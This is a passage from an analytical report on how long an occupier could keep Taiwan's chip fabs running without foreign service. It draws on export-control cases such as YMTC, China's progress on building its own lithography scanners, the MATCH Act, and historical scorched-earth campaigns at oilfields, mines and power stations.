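Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted exports to advanced Chinese fabs and barred American citizens and residents from supporting production there without a licence. Within about a week, KLA and Lam Research had begun withdrawing their staff from YMTC. In December, the Commerce Department put YMTC on the same blacklist as Jinhua.

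The main effect was to stop YMTC's expansion. New American tools no longer arrived, the makers' staff were not there to install the ones just delivered, and YMTC cut jobs. That December, the market research firm TrendForce suggested that the company might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024.

The lines that were already running stayed in operation. In October 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made, found a YMTC chip with 232 layers of memory cells in an ordinary consumer drive and judged it the most advanced of its kind on sale. YMTC had introduced its 232-layer technology before the blacklisting, so the chip partly reflected earlier work. Earlier work is a weaker explanation for what came later. In early 2025 TechInsights found a newer YMTC chip with about 270 layers, and by the autumn of 2025, three years after the engineers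 left, press estimates put the company's capacity at around 130,000 wafers a month, more than when the controls began.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2023 that YMTC had spent about $7 billion of new capital, much of it on replacing American equipment and developing parts with Chinese suppliers, and was seeking more.

Of the available cases, YMTC's is the most relevant to the Council on Foreign Relations' proposal that American toolmakers stop servicing captured fabs. Makers of modern flash memory stack the cells vertically, which makes etching and deposition the hardest steps, and YMTC had relied on American tools for both. It kept producing after losing those suppliers. ChinaTalk notes that American toolmakers have also been barred from servicing other advanced Chinese fabs for more than four years. Chinese chipmakers have nevertheless continued to supply Huawei with AI chips.

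However, YMTC kept its lithography service. Dutch and Japanese rules still let ASML and Tokyo Electron service machines in Chinese fabs, including models they could no longer sell there. So if only the American toolmakers withdrew, a captured fab would probably still be running a year later. YMTC's experience doesn't show how long the fab would last if ASML left too.

### Machine shops in Russia

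Russian arms factories depend heavily on foreign computer-controlled machine tools, and the makers withdrew from Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The American firm Haas and the German-Japanese firm DMG Mori stopped their Russian business in March. Siemens, whose controllers run many tools built by other companies, announced in May that it would leave.

Russian factories lost access to new machines, official repairs and software support, but the machines they already had kept working. A year after the withdrawal, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, put Russia's output of Iskander ballistic missiles at about six a month. In mid-2025, just over three years after the withdrawal, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making 60 to 70 Iskander and Kinzhal ballistic missiles a month. The two figures come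 from different sources and cover slightly different weapons, and Ukrainian officials have reasons to stress the threat. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with an industry that was coming to a halt for lack of service engineers.

China supplied many of the replacement machines. A *Financial Times* analysis of Russian customs records found that monthly shipments of Chinese computer-controlled machine tools rose from $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023. Russian factories could replace machines so quickly that they hardly needed to repair the old ones. Moscow also spent heavily on weapons in these years, and nobody knows how many missiles it would have built if its suppliers had stayed.

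Russian carmakers did much worse. They built roughly 450,000 passenger cars in 2022, about a third of the previous year's total, because foreign firms had stopped sending components that go into every car. A plant that loses its repair service declines as its machines wear out, while one that loses a part or material it needs for every unit stops when its stock runs out. Fabs depend on both, and the resists and special gases they use on every wafer would probably run out well before their scanners wore out.

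A scanner is also far more specialised than a lathe. Independent mechanics all over the world can replace a machine tool's bearings or retrofit another company's controller, but none offer comparable repairs for an EUV light source.

### The MATCH Act

American legislators are trying to cut off the service that YMTC kept. The MATCH Act, the bill that defines servicing so broadly, would push the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking tools to adopt American restrictions on advanced Chinese fabs. Republicans and Democrats introduced it in both houses of Congress on April 2, 2026. By the summer, senators were planning to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office.

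The servicing rule has become weaker. The version introduced in April required a licence for any servicing at a covered Chinese fab and required officials to refuse such licences. Two weeks later, after toolmakers and allies had objected, Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported that the bill still required licences but no longer required officials to refuse them. The narrower bill focuses on fabs run by YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

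One clause leaves some doubt about how much changed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up, requires officials to certify each year that they review export licences with a presumption of denial and servicing licences "under the same standard." That could mean the same presumption, or only that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike.

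In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on December 3. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal describes the servicing rule in the defence package as a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission, not as an outright ban.

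Faisal reports that the bill would give allies 150 days to match the American rules, the same as in the original bill. The House committee's text allowed 240. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's machines, on the grounds that they contain or depend on American technology. A company that ignored the controls could face fines or lose access to American components. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the 150 days would end on May 30, 2027.

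The Dutch government objects to being overruled on its own exports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament in written answers that the Netherlands had raised objections with Congress and the US government, particularly to the bill's reach beyond American territory, the South China Morning Post reported. In June he met the commerce secretary and lawmakers in Washington to make the case, according to Sterling and Alper in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The foreign ministry calls the bill's extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable" and prefers to decide on licences case by case, IO+ reports.

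ASML has a commercial reason to agree, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, also told Bloomberg in January 2023 that if the Chinese could not get the machines, they would eventually develop their own. Critics of the MATCH Act make a similar argument about servicing. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), they warn that chipmakers cut off from maintenance could take their scanners apart, modify them and copy them.

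John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replied in the same article that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry in any case, and will eventually push ASML out of the market. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about speed. While ASML's engineers service the machines, a Chinese fab has little reason to risk its output on a local copy of a laser chamber. Once they leave, the makers of such copies have guaranteed customers and learn from every part that fails. On the other hand, a fab that spends three years learning to repair its old scanners loses some of that time for making chips, and the bill's supporters want that delay. Which effect is larger depends on how long the scanners last without service, which nobody has established.

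Even a strict law might not lead to a full withdrawal of service. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, points out that the White House would have discretion over enforcement, and that China could retaliate against the Netherlands, perhaps by restricting rare earths. IO+ also reports that, under decrees China adopted in 2026, it can heavily penalise a foreign company for abandoning a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could then have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

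### Stockpiles

Chinese chipmakers have had plenty of time to prepare. American officials were already pressing the Dutch to stop servicing machines in China in the spring of 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. With that public warning, SMIC has had more than two and a half years to order spare parts. The MATCH Act would add months more, and officials could extend its deadline for an ally only after certifying that the extension was worth the risk of further stockpiling.

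Purchases of whole machines are fairly well documented. Moolenaar's committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the world's five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. IO+ reports that purchases of DUV scanners alone came to more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. China was also building many new fabs that needed tools immediately, so not all of this equipment was hoarded. IO+ also reports that YMTC and CXMT have stored enough DUV scanners for three years of expansion, but it gives no source, so this figure deserves less weight.

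Stocks of parts matter more for run-down time, and they are much harder for outsiders to count. A count of installed machines does not include a spare laser chamber in a warehouse, and neither fabs nor their suppliers have any reason to publish how many parts they hold. If a chipmaker really has three years' worth of machines in storage, it could also strip many of them for parts instead of installing them.

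### How an occupied fab would differ

All of these factories had advantages that an army in Taiwan might lack. YMTC could anticipate the controls and had developed its own process over several years. It kept its managers, technicians and electricity, and some foreign suppliers continued to visit. Russian factories could order from China. Even Jinhua, which fared worst, kept its building, its equipment and the support of a government that was not at war.

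An invasion could remove most of these things in the same week. The American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers would probably all leave, TSMC's engineers might flee or refuse to work, and shipments of resist and gases would stop. A captured fab would therefore probably do worse than YMTC has.

The occupier might be better off in one respect than these cases suggest. China already has workers who can maintain DUV scanners, many of them trained by ASML, as well as hundreds of similar machines and whatever parts its chipmakers have stockpiled. Chinese engineers could arrive in Hsinchu knowing how to service most of the lithography machines there. They would have little or no experience servicing the EUV scanners, and the only spare parts for those would be the ones TSMC had in stock.

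## How long China is taking to build the machines it cannot buy

Once spare parts ran out, an occupier would have to build its own lithography scanners to keep making advanced chips. China has been trying to build them for years, with plenty of money, capable engineers and strong state backing. Its progress is the best available evidence of how long it takes to replace lithography machines that a country has been denied.

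*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) traces the effort back to 2002, when Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) set out to make DUV scanners with state support. The most sought-after DUV machine is the immersion scanner, which prints finer patterns with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The timeline below combines that paper's dates with those in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) and DutchNews.

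| Date | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A national industrial plan makes domestic EUV a goal | |
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks EUV sales to China under US pressure; China starts recruiting chip experts abroad | |
| 2022 | | Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, opens in Shanghai |
| September 2023 | | The Netherlands tightens controls on ASML's better DUV machines |
| Early 2025 | A secret laboratory in Shenzhen completes a prototype | |
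| September 2025 | | The *Financial Times* reports that SMIC is testing a Yuliangsheng scanner |
| July 2026 | | A state-owned company reportedly starts production |
| Late 2026 | No publicly known working chip | About five machines planned for the year |

### Five DUV machines a year

SMEE had little success. According to Low and colleagues, it made about $50 million from one DUV scanner in the early 2010s and then dropped it for lack of interest. It has sold very few of the more advanced model it prototyped in 2011. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a home-grown scanner in its fab. SMEE therefore lost feedback as well as sales, because a scanner maker learns what is wrong with its machines mostly by watching them print real wafers. A fab that could still buy from ASML would have lost money by helping SMEE.

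The export controls gave Chinese fabs a reason to help develop domestic machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a Reuters story from July 2026, identifies the new producer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Headlines called this mass production, which overstates the scale.

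ASML typically delivers about 130 immersion scanners a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Many critical components of the Chinese machine still come from Japan, and supply delays have limited output. The first units are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing, not for volume production. Nobody has published how many wafers they print per hour or how accurately they align one layer with the next. The *Financial Times* compared Yuliangsheng's design with a scanner ASML released in 2008.

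China may lose ASML's service, and at 20 machines a year it would be slow to replace the tools that depend on it. @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, cites an estimate that 350 of the advanced lithography tools ASML supports are operating in China. Replacing them at that rate would take more than 17 years, even if each Chinese scanner were as productive as the one it replaced. Output will presumably grow, but it would have to grow a lot to replace them quickly.

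China has replaced other chipmaking machines much faster than lithography machines. In 2025 domestic suppliers passed 40 percent of the Chinese market for etching and deposition tools. Their share of the lithography market was 18 percent, mostly in equipment for older chips and packaging. YMTC, which once bought about half of its equipment from American companies, is moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The time China needs to replace a machine it cannot buy therefore depends on the type of machine, and a fab that needs all of them will wait longest for lithography.

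### The prototype in Shenzhen

The Chinese EUV machine that Reuters described in December 2025 fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's scanner is about the size of a school bus. The team tried and failed to match ASML's size, then made the machine many times larger to get more power. It generates EUV light, but two people with knowledge of the project said it had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

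Chinese researchers can make EUV light, but their light sources still fall well short of what production machines need. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts with one kind of source, while ASML's production machines use about 600. At 100 watts, exposing each wafer takes roughly six times as long. Another team, led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into usable light, but a commercial machine needs roughly 5.5 percent.

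Chinese companies were talking more openly about EUV by the autumn of 2026. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, had confirmed that China was developing its own machines. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype light source, claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese, and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found South Korean specialists unimpressed. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University recalled the stir over an earlier Chinese DUV machine and had still not heard, years later, of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Both may be biased, since South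 Korea competes with China in chips, but a light source is only one part of a scanner, and this one reportedly falls far short of commercial performance.

### Thirteen years, or more

ASML is the only company that has taken EUV from prototype to product. It shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with its EUV scanners thirteen years later, in 2019. (ASML counts eighteen years, from its first working prototype in 2001.) If the Shenzhen machine of 2025 is about as good as those demonstration machines were, and China moves at ASML's pace, it will reach commercial production around 2038.

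Low and colleagues make this calculation in two ways, and they take as their finishing line 2020, when TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV. (The "5-nanometre" label is the name of a generation of chips, not the size of anything on them.) Their first method matches the prototype to ASML machines from 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years from that line:

2025 + 12 to 14 years = 2037 to 2039

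Their second method starts with the whole industry's effort, which took 23 years from the founding of an American EUV consortium in 1997. China's effort began in earnest in either 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts as earnest:

2015 or 2021 + 23 years = 2038 or 2044

Measured from the 2019 denial, these dates imply a delay of 18 to 25 years.

Analysts at the bank UBS reached a similar view in 2026 by comparing patents on light sources and lasers. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, they placed China roughly where ASML stood in 2004, fifteen years before it mass-produced EUV machines, and they expect no viable Chinese alternative within a decade. Patents are an odd way to measure a secret project, because its engineers may prefer not to publish what they know. Patents on light sources and lasers are also a poor measure of progress on mirrors,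 where the Shenzhen team is reportedly furthest behind.

UBS expects immersion DUV to reach high-volume manufacturing in two to five years, or about 2028 to 2031. Low and colleagues give 2032 to 2038 for a harder milestone, the large-scale commercial use of Chinese scanners that can make 7-nanometre chips, so the two forecasts could both be right.

People inside China's EUV project gave 2030 as the date for working chips from a prototype. A laboratory can make a few such chips long before a fab can make millions at a tolerable cost. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis has predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030, but Low and colleagues note that ASML's machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

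ASML's record is only one case, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that EUV works and which approaches failed. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its plasma before it settled on tin, so China can start with tin. The third phase of China's state chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, with lithography as an explicit target. AI may also speed up the engineering, though Low and colleagues consider the size of the effect very uncertain. But ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, and its biggest customers invested in the company to keep the work going. Commercial EUV production in the early 2030s would be remarkably fast, but the forecasts are too crude to rule it out.

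### What a captured machine teaches

An occupier of Taiwan would have dozens of complete EUV scanners to take apart, which the Shenzhen team apparently lacked. Gilli and colleagues argue that this would help less than people expect. Engineers who dismantle a scanner can learn about its components, subsystems and some of its design choices, but not how to make all the parts work together, which ASML learned through years of trial and error. They also don't gain ASML's relationships with its suppliers or the skill to maintain the machine. The parts have to work together within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom, so a small error in temperature, vibration or alignment can spoil the wafer even if every component is a good copy.

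Much of what Reuters found in Shenzhen fits this argument. The team got parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. But people familiar with the project said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers on the team.

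But the argument has a gap, because China may still be able to hire people who have the knowledge that does not come with the machine. It offered such recruits signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some worked under false names. The project has also tried to build hands-on skill from scratch by having around 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together. A camera over each desk records their work, and those who succeed get a bonus.

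The point about suppliers is stronger. Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's shortcomings largely on the difficulty of getting optics like those of Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's mirrors. A single mirror takes months to produce, and the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. An engineer can measure a captured mirror very precisely and still not know how to polish another one. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* says there is also no complete set of plans to steal, because the knowledge is spread across thousands of suppliers.

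Leaders of the Chinese industry seem to agree about integration. According to a press report that user nl posted on the SemiWiki forum, SMIC's co-founder, the chairmen of YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, and several others wrote in February 2026 that China had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, optics and the stages that move the wafer. They treated combining these as a task for a national effort. Nobody has tested the claim about maintenance, because the prototype has never had to run day and night in a fab.

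In June 2026 the United States suggested that China might have skipped some of this work. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, DutchNews reported, citing Bloomberg. ASML replied that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component specially designed for one. The company also said that nobody could easily move such a large machine unnoticed, let alone run it without ASML's knowledge. Unnamed American officials accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment but declined to give evidence, and none has since become public.

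China therefore seems unlikely to have a complete, working scanner. It is more plausible that it has parts of one. ASML's denial doesn't rule that out, because it covers only what ASML itself shipped, not what others may have resold. A complete machine would be extremely valuable to the Shenzhen team, who could copy it and test their own parts against it. But it would not produce many chips, and the team would still have to find someone who could make the mirrors.

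### Printing one layer several times

While its engineers worked on new scanners, China went on making fairly advanced chips with the DUV machines it already had. The technique is multiple patterning, and the Rayleigh formula shows why it is necessary. An immersion scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an NA of 1.35, and k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is therefore

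0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

Such lines, with equally wide gaps between them, repeat about every 71 nanometres, a distance called the pitch. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, TSMC's 7-nanometre chips have a minimum metal pitch of 40 nanometres and its 5-nanometre chips 28, so one exposure is not enough for either.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning gets around the limit by letting other machines do part of the work:

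1. The scanner prints lines at four times the final pitch, or 112 nanometres for a 5-nanometre chip, which is well within its ability.
2. A deposition machine coats the sides of each line with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the original line and leaves the two strips of film, which doubles the number of lines.
4. The fab repeats the coating and etching, and there are now four lines for every one that the scanner printed.
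5. Further exposures cut the lines to the right lengths, and each has to align with what is already there.

Other versions split one dense pattern among several masks and print the parts in turn. Either way, the fab does more work per layer and has more chances to ruin the wafer.

A government can bear the extra expense. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2023 that doubling the cost of lithography on a 14-nanometre chip would raise the wafer's total cost by only about 19 percent. Scanner time and yield are more serious limits. As an invented example, suppose a layer needs three DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure, and the yield falls from 80 to 40 percent. If the two scanners expose wafers equally fast, the DUV scanner contributes to one-sixth as many good chips per hour. A country with hundreds of scanners can tolerate this loss for a while, but an occupier with a few dozen and no spare parts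 would find it much harder.

China has nonetheless made advanced chips with older DUV machines far sooner than it could build its own EUV machines. The Netherlands blocked EUV sales in 2019, and by 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC. That took four years, compared with perhaps two decades for China to produce its own EUV machines. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC already had over a hundred DUV machines in early 2023, enough to make well over 100,000 wafers of 7-nanometre chips a month if it used them all for that purpose. A second Chinese chipmaker, Huali, was preparing its own 7-nanometre process by March 2026, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce relayed.

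Multiple patterning is an inferior substitute for the machines China cannot buy. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones. Low and colleagues report that SMIC has been trying to reach 5 nanometres but has apparently not achieved a viable yield. Gilli and colleagues expect multiple patterning to become steadily less competitive from 5 nanometres onward. It also depends on DUV scanners, which foreign governments can deny China too.

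### What China never lost

China lacks one kind of machine but has nearly everything else, and it can still buy a great deal abroad. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the photoresist that the country's DUV lithography uses, according to Low and colleagues, and most of the world's supply comes from Japan. If Japan stopped selling it, Chinese fabs would struggle even if their scanners were Chinese. An actor that had also lost its other machines and supplies, and the chance to import more, would need longer than China, but China's experience doesn't show how much longer.

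A desperate actor might be faster. For most of SMEE's history, Chinese fabs could buy better scanners from ASML and did, so many of the years since 2002 were not years of all-out effort. Without that option, the fabs would have had to use SMEE's machines and help improve them. The forecasts are also for commercial production, and someone who needed only a few thousand chips, at any price, could stop development much earlier.

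## Scorched-earth campaigns and what the occupier got afterwards

Retreating owners usually leave an occupying army something to work with, even when they try to destroy everything. Owners have wrecked oilfields, mines and power stations to keep them from invaders, but no one has yet done this to a modern chip fab. For some of the wrecked sites, historians and official surveys have recorded what the occupier produced afterwards. The results vary enormously. Germany got almost nothing from the Soviet oilfield at Maikop, but at the manganese mines of Nikopol it passed the pre-war output in about a year.

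### Romanian oil, 1916

Romania pumped about 1.8 million tonnes of oil in 1914, according to *Petroleum* (Gliech, 2015), and Germany bought much of it. Romania joined the Allies in 1916, and by November German troops were approaching the oilfields around Ploiești. Britain sent Colonel John Norton-Griffiths, an engineer, to destroy the oilfields before they arrived. The Romanian government reluctantly consented, according to Europe Centenary, a website on the history of the war.

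The crews barely finished in time. They burned the refineries at Moreni on November 28 but did not start preparing Ploiești until December 3. Europe Centenary reports that the fire at the Câmpina refinery began on December 5, almost as German troops entered the town. GEO ExPro's *The Winning of Romanian Oil* counts more than 1,500 wells disabled and 70 refineries destroyed.

The Germans could not restart Romanian oil production until spring 1917, according to a 2009 blog post, *The destruction of the Romanian oil wells in 1916*. Europe Centenary's *The evolution of the Romanian economy under the German military administration 1917-1918* puts oil output at 666,841 tonnes in 1917 (37 percent of the 1914 level) and 817,921 tonnes in 1918 (45 percent).

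Other sources give different figures for 1918. Gliech gives only 100,000 tonnes, which is probably an error, since it would mean that output collapsed after a year of repairs. *The Prize* (1991), Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, puts output that year at 80 percent of the 1914 level. So within two years the Germans had restored between just under half and four-fifths of the old output, with some help from geologists at the Romanian company Steaua Română.

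The fires also burned 800 million litres of crude (roughly 700,000 tonnes), about as much as the Germans pumped in all of 1917.

### Mines and power in Ukraine, 1941

The Soviet Union had more time, because Germany invaded in June 1941 but reached the industrial districts of eastern Ukraine only between mid-August and October. *Occupying Ukraine* (Priemel, 2015) describes how Soviet authorities had by then shipped whole plants east with their workers and blown up much of what they could not move. The official Soviet count is 1,523 enterprises evacuated from all threatened regions in the second half of 1941.

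German engineers were astonished by how much equipment was gone. They found 2,550 of the 26,400 electric motors in the steel industry along the Dnieper. The steelworks at Zaporizhzhia had 20 of its 4,000 left. Elsewhere Soviet crews had carried off entire rolling mills, including single pieces weighing up to 100 tonnes. Riedel (1973), in *Bergbau und Eisenhüttenindustrie in der Ukraine unter deutscher Besatzung (1941-1944)*, concludes that missing machines usually hindered the Germans much more than blast damage did. Only about 30 percent of the skilled workers and engineers in the Dnieper iron industry stayed, compared with up to 80 percent of the unskilled workers.

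The Germans wanted the region's manganese above all, a metal that steelmakers need and Germany mostly lacked. The mines at Nikopol had produced about 100,000 tonnes of ore a month. When the Germans took them in August 1941, the shafts were flooding, fire had destroyed the wooden winding towers, and every hoist, compressor and fan was missing or badly damaged.

The Germans concentrated on 14 of the roughly 50 shafts. They stripped tens of thousands of tonnes of machinery from the nearby iron mines at Kryvyi Rih and let parts of those mines flood to save electricity for Nikopol. They could spare the iron mines because they already had iron ore from Sweden and Lorraine. Output reached 18,115 tonnes in March 1942 and 50,000 in June, and by September it had passed the pre-war high.

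The outcome for coal was very different. The Donbas, the coalfield in eastern Ukraine, had supplied nearly 60 percent of Soviet coal, according to Penter, in *Die lokale Gesellschaft im Donbass unter deutscher Okkupation 1941-1943*. German planners' percentages imply that its mines had produced around 200,000 tonnes a day. From November 1941 to the end of January 1942, they produced 9,000 tonnes in total.

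The main obstacle was a shortage of electricity. The mines needed power to pump out water, but the surviving power stations needed coal, which the mines could not supply until they were dry. At the end of 1942 the region had 36,000 kilowatts available, about 5 percent of its former capacity, and 30,000 went to keeping water out of the mines. Even so, coal output rose to 392,000 tonnes that December, or 15,600 a day. By then the Germans had sent machinery worth 25 million marks and about 1,800 of their own staff.

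The Germans took over a year to repair the dam at Zaporizhzhia, which held Europe's largest hydroelectric station. Retreating Soviet forces had blown a gap of about 180 metres in the dam and wrecked most of the generators, and the water flooded nearby villages. The Germans put about 1,600 local labourers and 2,500 prisoners of war to work there, under engineers from firms such as Siemens. The station restarted on New Year's Eve 1942. By April 1943 it supplied 96 percent of the power used in the Dnieper region, though the region was using far less power than before the war.

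Soviet demolition was only one reason the Donbas recovered so little. Germany had not planned to revive Ukrainian industry, and Hitler did not order the coalfield rebuilt until June 1942. The occupiers also starved and killed people whose labour they needed. Priemel reports that at least 2 million of 3.35 million Soviet prisoners of war were dead by February 1942. When Hitler later assigned 60,000 men from the prison camps to the mines, only 8,200 were working there by the end of the year. Miners walked for days to find food, and German soldiers sometimes took it from them on the way back. An occupier that killed and starved fewer people would probably have got more coal from the same damaged mines.

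Over the whole occupation the Germans mined slightly more than 4 million tonnes of coal in the Donbas, less than a fifth of what the occupied East consumed. The Soviets denied Germany most of the coal and steel, but Germany still got the ore it needed most. Priemel thinks that without Ukraine's raw materials the German war machine would probably have stopped well before 1945.

### Maikop, 1942

When Germany advanced on the Soviet oilfields in the Caucasus, it expected to find them damaged. In the spring of 1941, the high command had set up a small unit to repair oil wells. According to Hayward (2000), in *Too Little, Too Late*, it enlarged the unit after the experience in Ukraine into an "Oil Brigade" of 10,794 men, with 1,142 vehicles and six aircraft.

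German tanks took Maikop on August 9, 1942. Twelve days later an inspector reported that only two wells there could be developed for use. The official Soviet history lists 755 wells destroyed in the area, and the demolition crews had also crippled the refineries by removing vital components. The Germans found only 4,000 cubic metres of stored oil. This fits Moscow's claim, reported in the Evening Post's *War in Caucasus* (1942), that it had moved the equipment and large stores of oil away in time.

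Even so, the timing may have been close. *Ebb and Flow*, a newspaper report from that August, relays a claim that the destruction had begun only the previous Thursday and needed another four or five days. The claim came second-hand from a correspondent in Stockholm, so it is not strong evidence.

On September 8, 1942, an official of the German brigade at Maikop warned that regular production would take at least another six months. The wells were badly damaged, and the terrain, which suited partisans, made it hard to bring in heavy drilling equipment. Hermann Göring, who ran the German war economy, complained in November that months had passed without any benefit. Yergin puts output in January 1943 at no more than 70 barrels a day, or about 10 tonnes. The Germans abandoned Maikop at the end of that month, before the official had expected regular production to begin.

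Even an intact oilfield would have been of limited use to German industry. A German report from March 1941 estimated that only 10,000 tonnes of oil a month could travel overland from the Caucasus to Germany, and the sea route was unsafe. But the German armies in southern Russia could have used the oil as fuel close to the wells.

### The Dutch East Indies, 1942

Japan went to war in December 1941 largely to get the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The Dutch had prepared for this and wrecked the oil installations at Tarakan and Balikpapan, on Borneo, before the Japanese took them in January 1942. Japan had threatened reprisals if anyone damaged Balikpapan, and in February its troops murdered about 80 Dutch prisoners and civilians there.

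Palembang, on Sumatra, was the most important refining centre. Japanese paratroopers landed near its refineries on February 14 to seize them before the Dutch could finish destroying them. They took one of the two big refineries almost intact, but the other was badly damaged.

According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American postwar study, all the southern oilfields that Japan captured produced a total of 65.1 million barrels in 1940. Output fell to 25.9 million barrels in 1942 and recovered to 49.6 million in 1943, about three-quarters of the 1940 level. Most of the oil came from the Dutch colony.

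Japan managed this by sending about 70 percent of its own oil-industry workers south, according to Yergin. But in May 1942 an American submarine sank the liner *Taiyo Maru*, drowning hundreds of people, many of them oil technicians.

In the end transport limited Japan more than production did. The oil fields produced about 4 million barrels a month in 1943, but tankers carried only around 1.75 million to Japan that August, according to Financial History (2020). In October 1944, with American submarines hunting them, the tankers carried 300,000.

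### Why some occupiers got so much more

The table sets these cases side by side. The share compares the highest output on record under the occupier with output before the demolition.

| Asset and date of capture | Before | Just after | Highest under occupation | Share | Time from capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian oil, December 1916 | 1.8 million tonnes a year | None until spring 1917 | 818,000 tonnes in 1918 (Europe Centenary) | 45% (Yergin: 80%) | Second year |
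| Nikopol manganese, August 1941 | About 100,000 tonnes a month | None | Above the pre-war high, September 1942 | Over 100% | 13 months |
| Donbas coal, October 1941 | About 200,000 tonnes a day | About 100 tonnes a day | 15,600 tonnes a day, December 1942 | 8% or less | 14 months |
| Dnieper power station, October 1941 | Europe's largest hydroelectric station | None | 96% of the region's reduced demand, April 1943 | Unknown | 18 months |
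| Maikop oil, August 1942 | At most 3 million tonnes a year | None | About 10 tonnes a day, January 1943 | Well under 1% | 5 months |
| Southern oilfields, January to March 1942 | 65.1 million barrels a year | 25.9 million in 1942 | 49.6 million in 1943 | 76% | Second year |

(The Maikop figure is a ceiling. Hayward gives a tenth of Soviet output for Maikop and Grozny together, and Grozny produced part of that.)

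Warning time explains some of the differences. The Soviets had two to four months to empty the Dnieper steelworks and did so thoroughly. At Mariupol, German troops arrived so quickly that they found two large steelworks still running. As at Palembang, the speed of the attack mattered more than any plan the owners had made. A denial plan that needs several days of work at the site is therefore vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it and sends paratroopers first.

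A single plant left intact can seriously weaken a denial campaign. The intact Mariupol steelworks supplied electricity to the wrecked coalfield and received orders to make repair parts for it. An occupier can also benefit from plants that were only partly destroyed. Nikopol and Kryvyi Rih were both in ruins, but the Germans still assembled a working manganese industry from what was left of the two. Soviet crews had removed or destroyed about 90 percent of the motors in the Dnieper steel industry, but even that much destruction is inadequate if the remaining 10 percent is enough to make the one product the occupier needs.

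An occupier who stripped damaged fabs in Taiwan for parts would face a harder job than the Germans did. Many engineers in Germany knew how to equip a mine, and the shallow shafts at Nikopol needed only wooden winding towers, which carpenters could rebuild.

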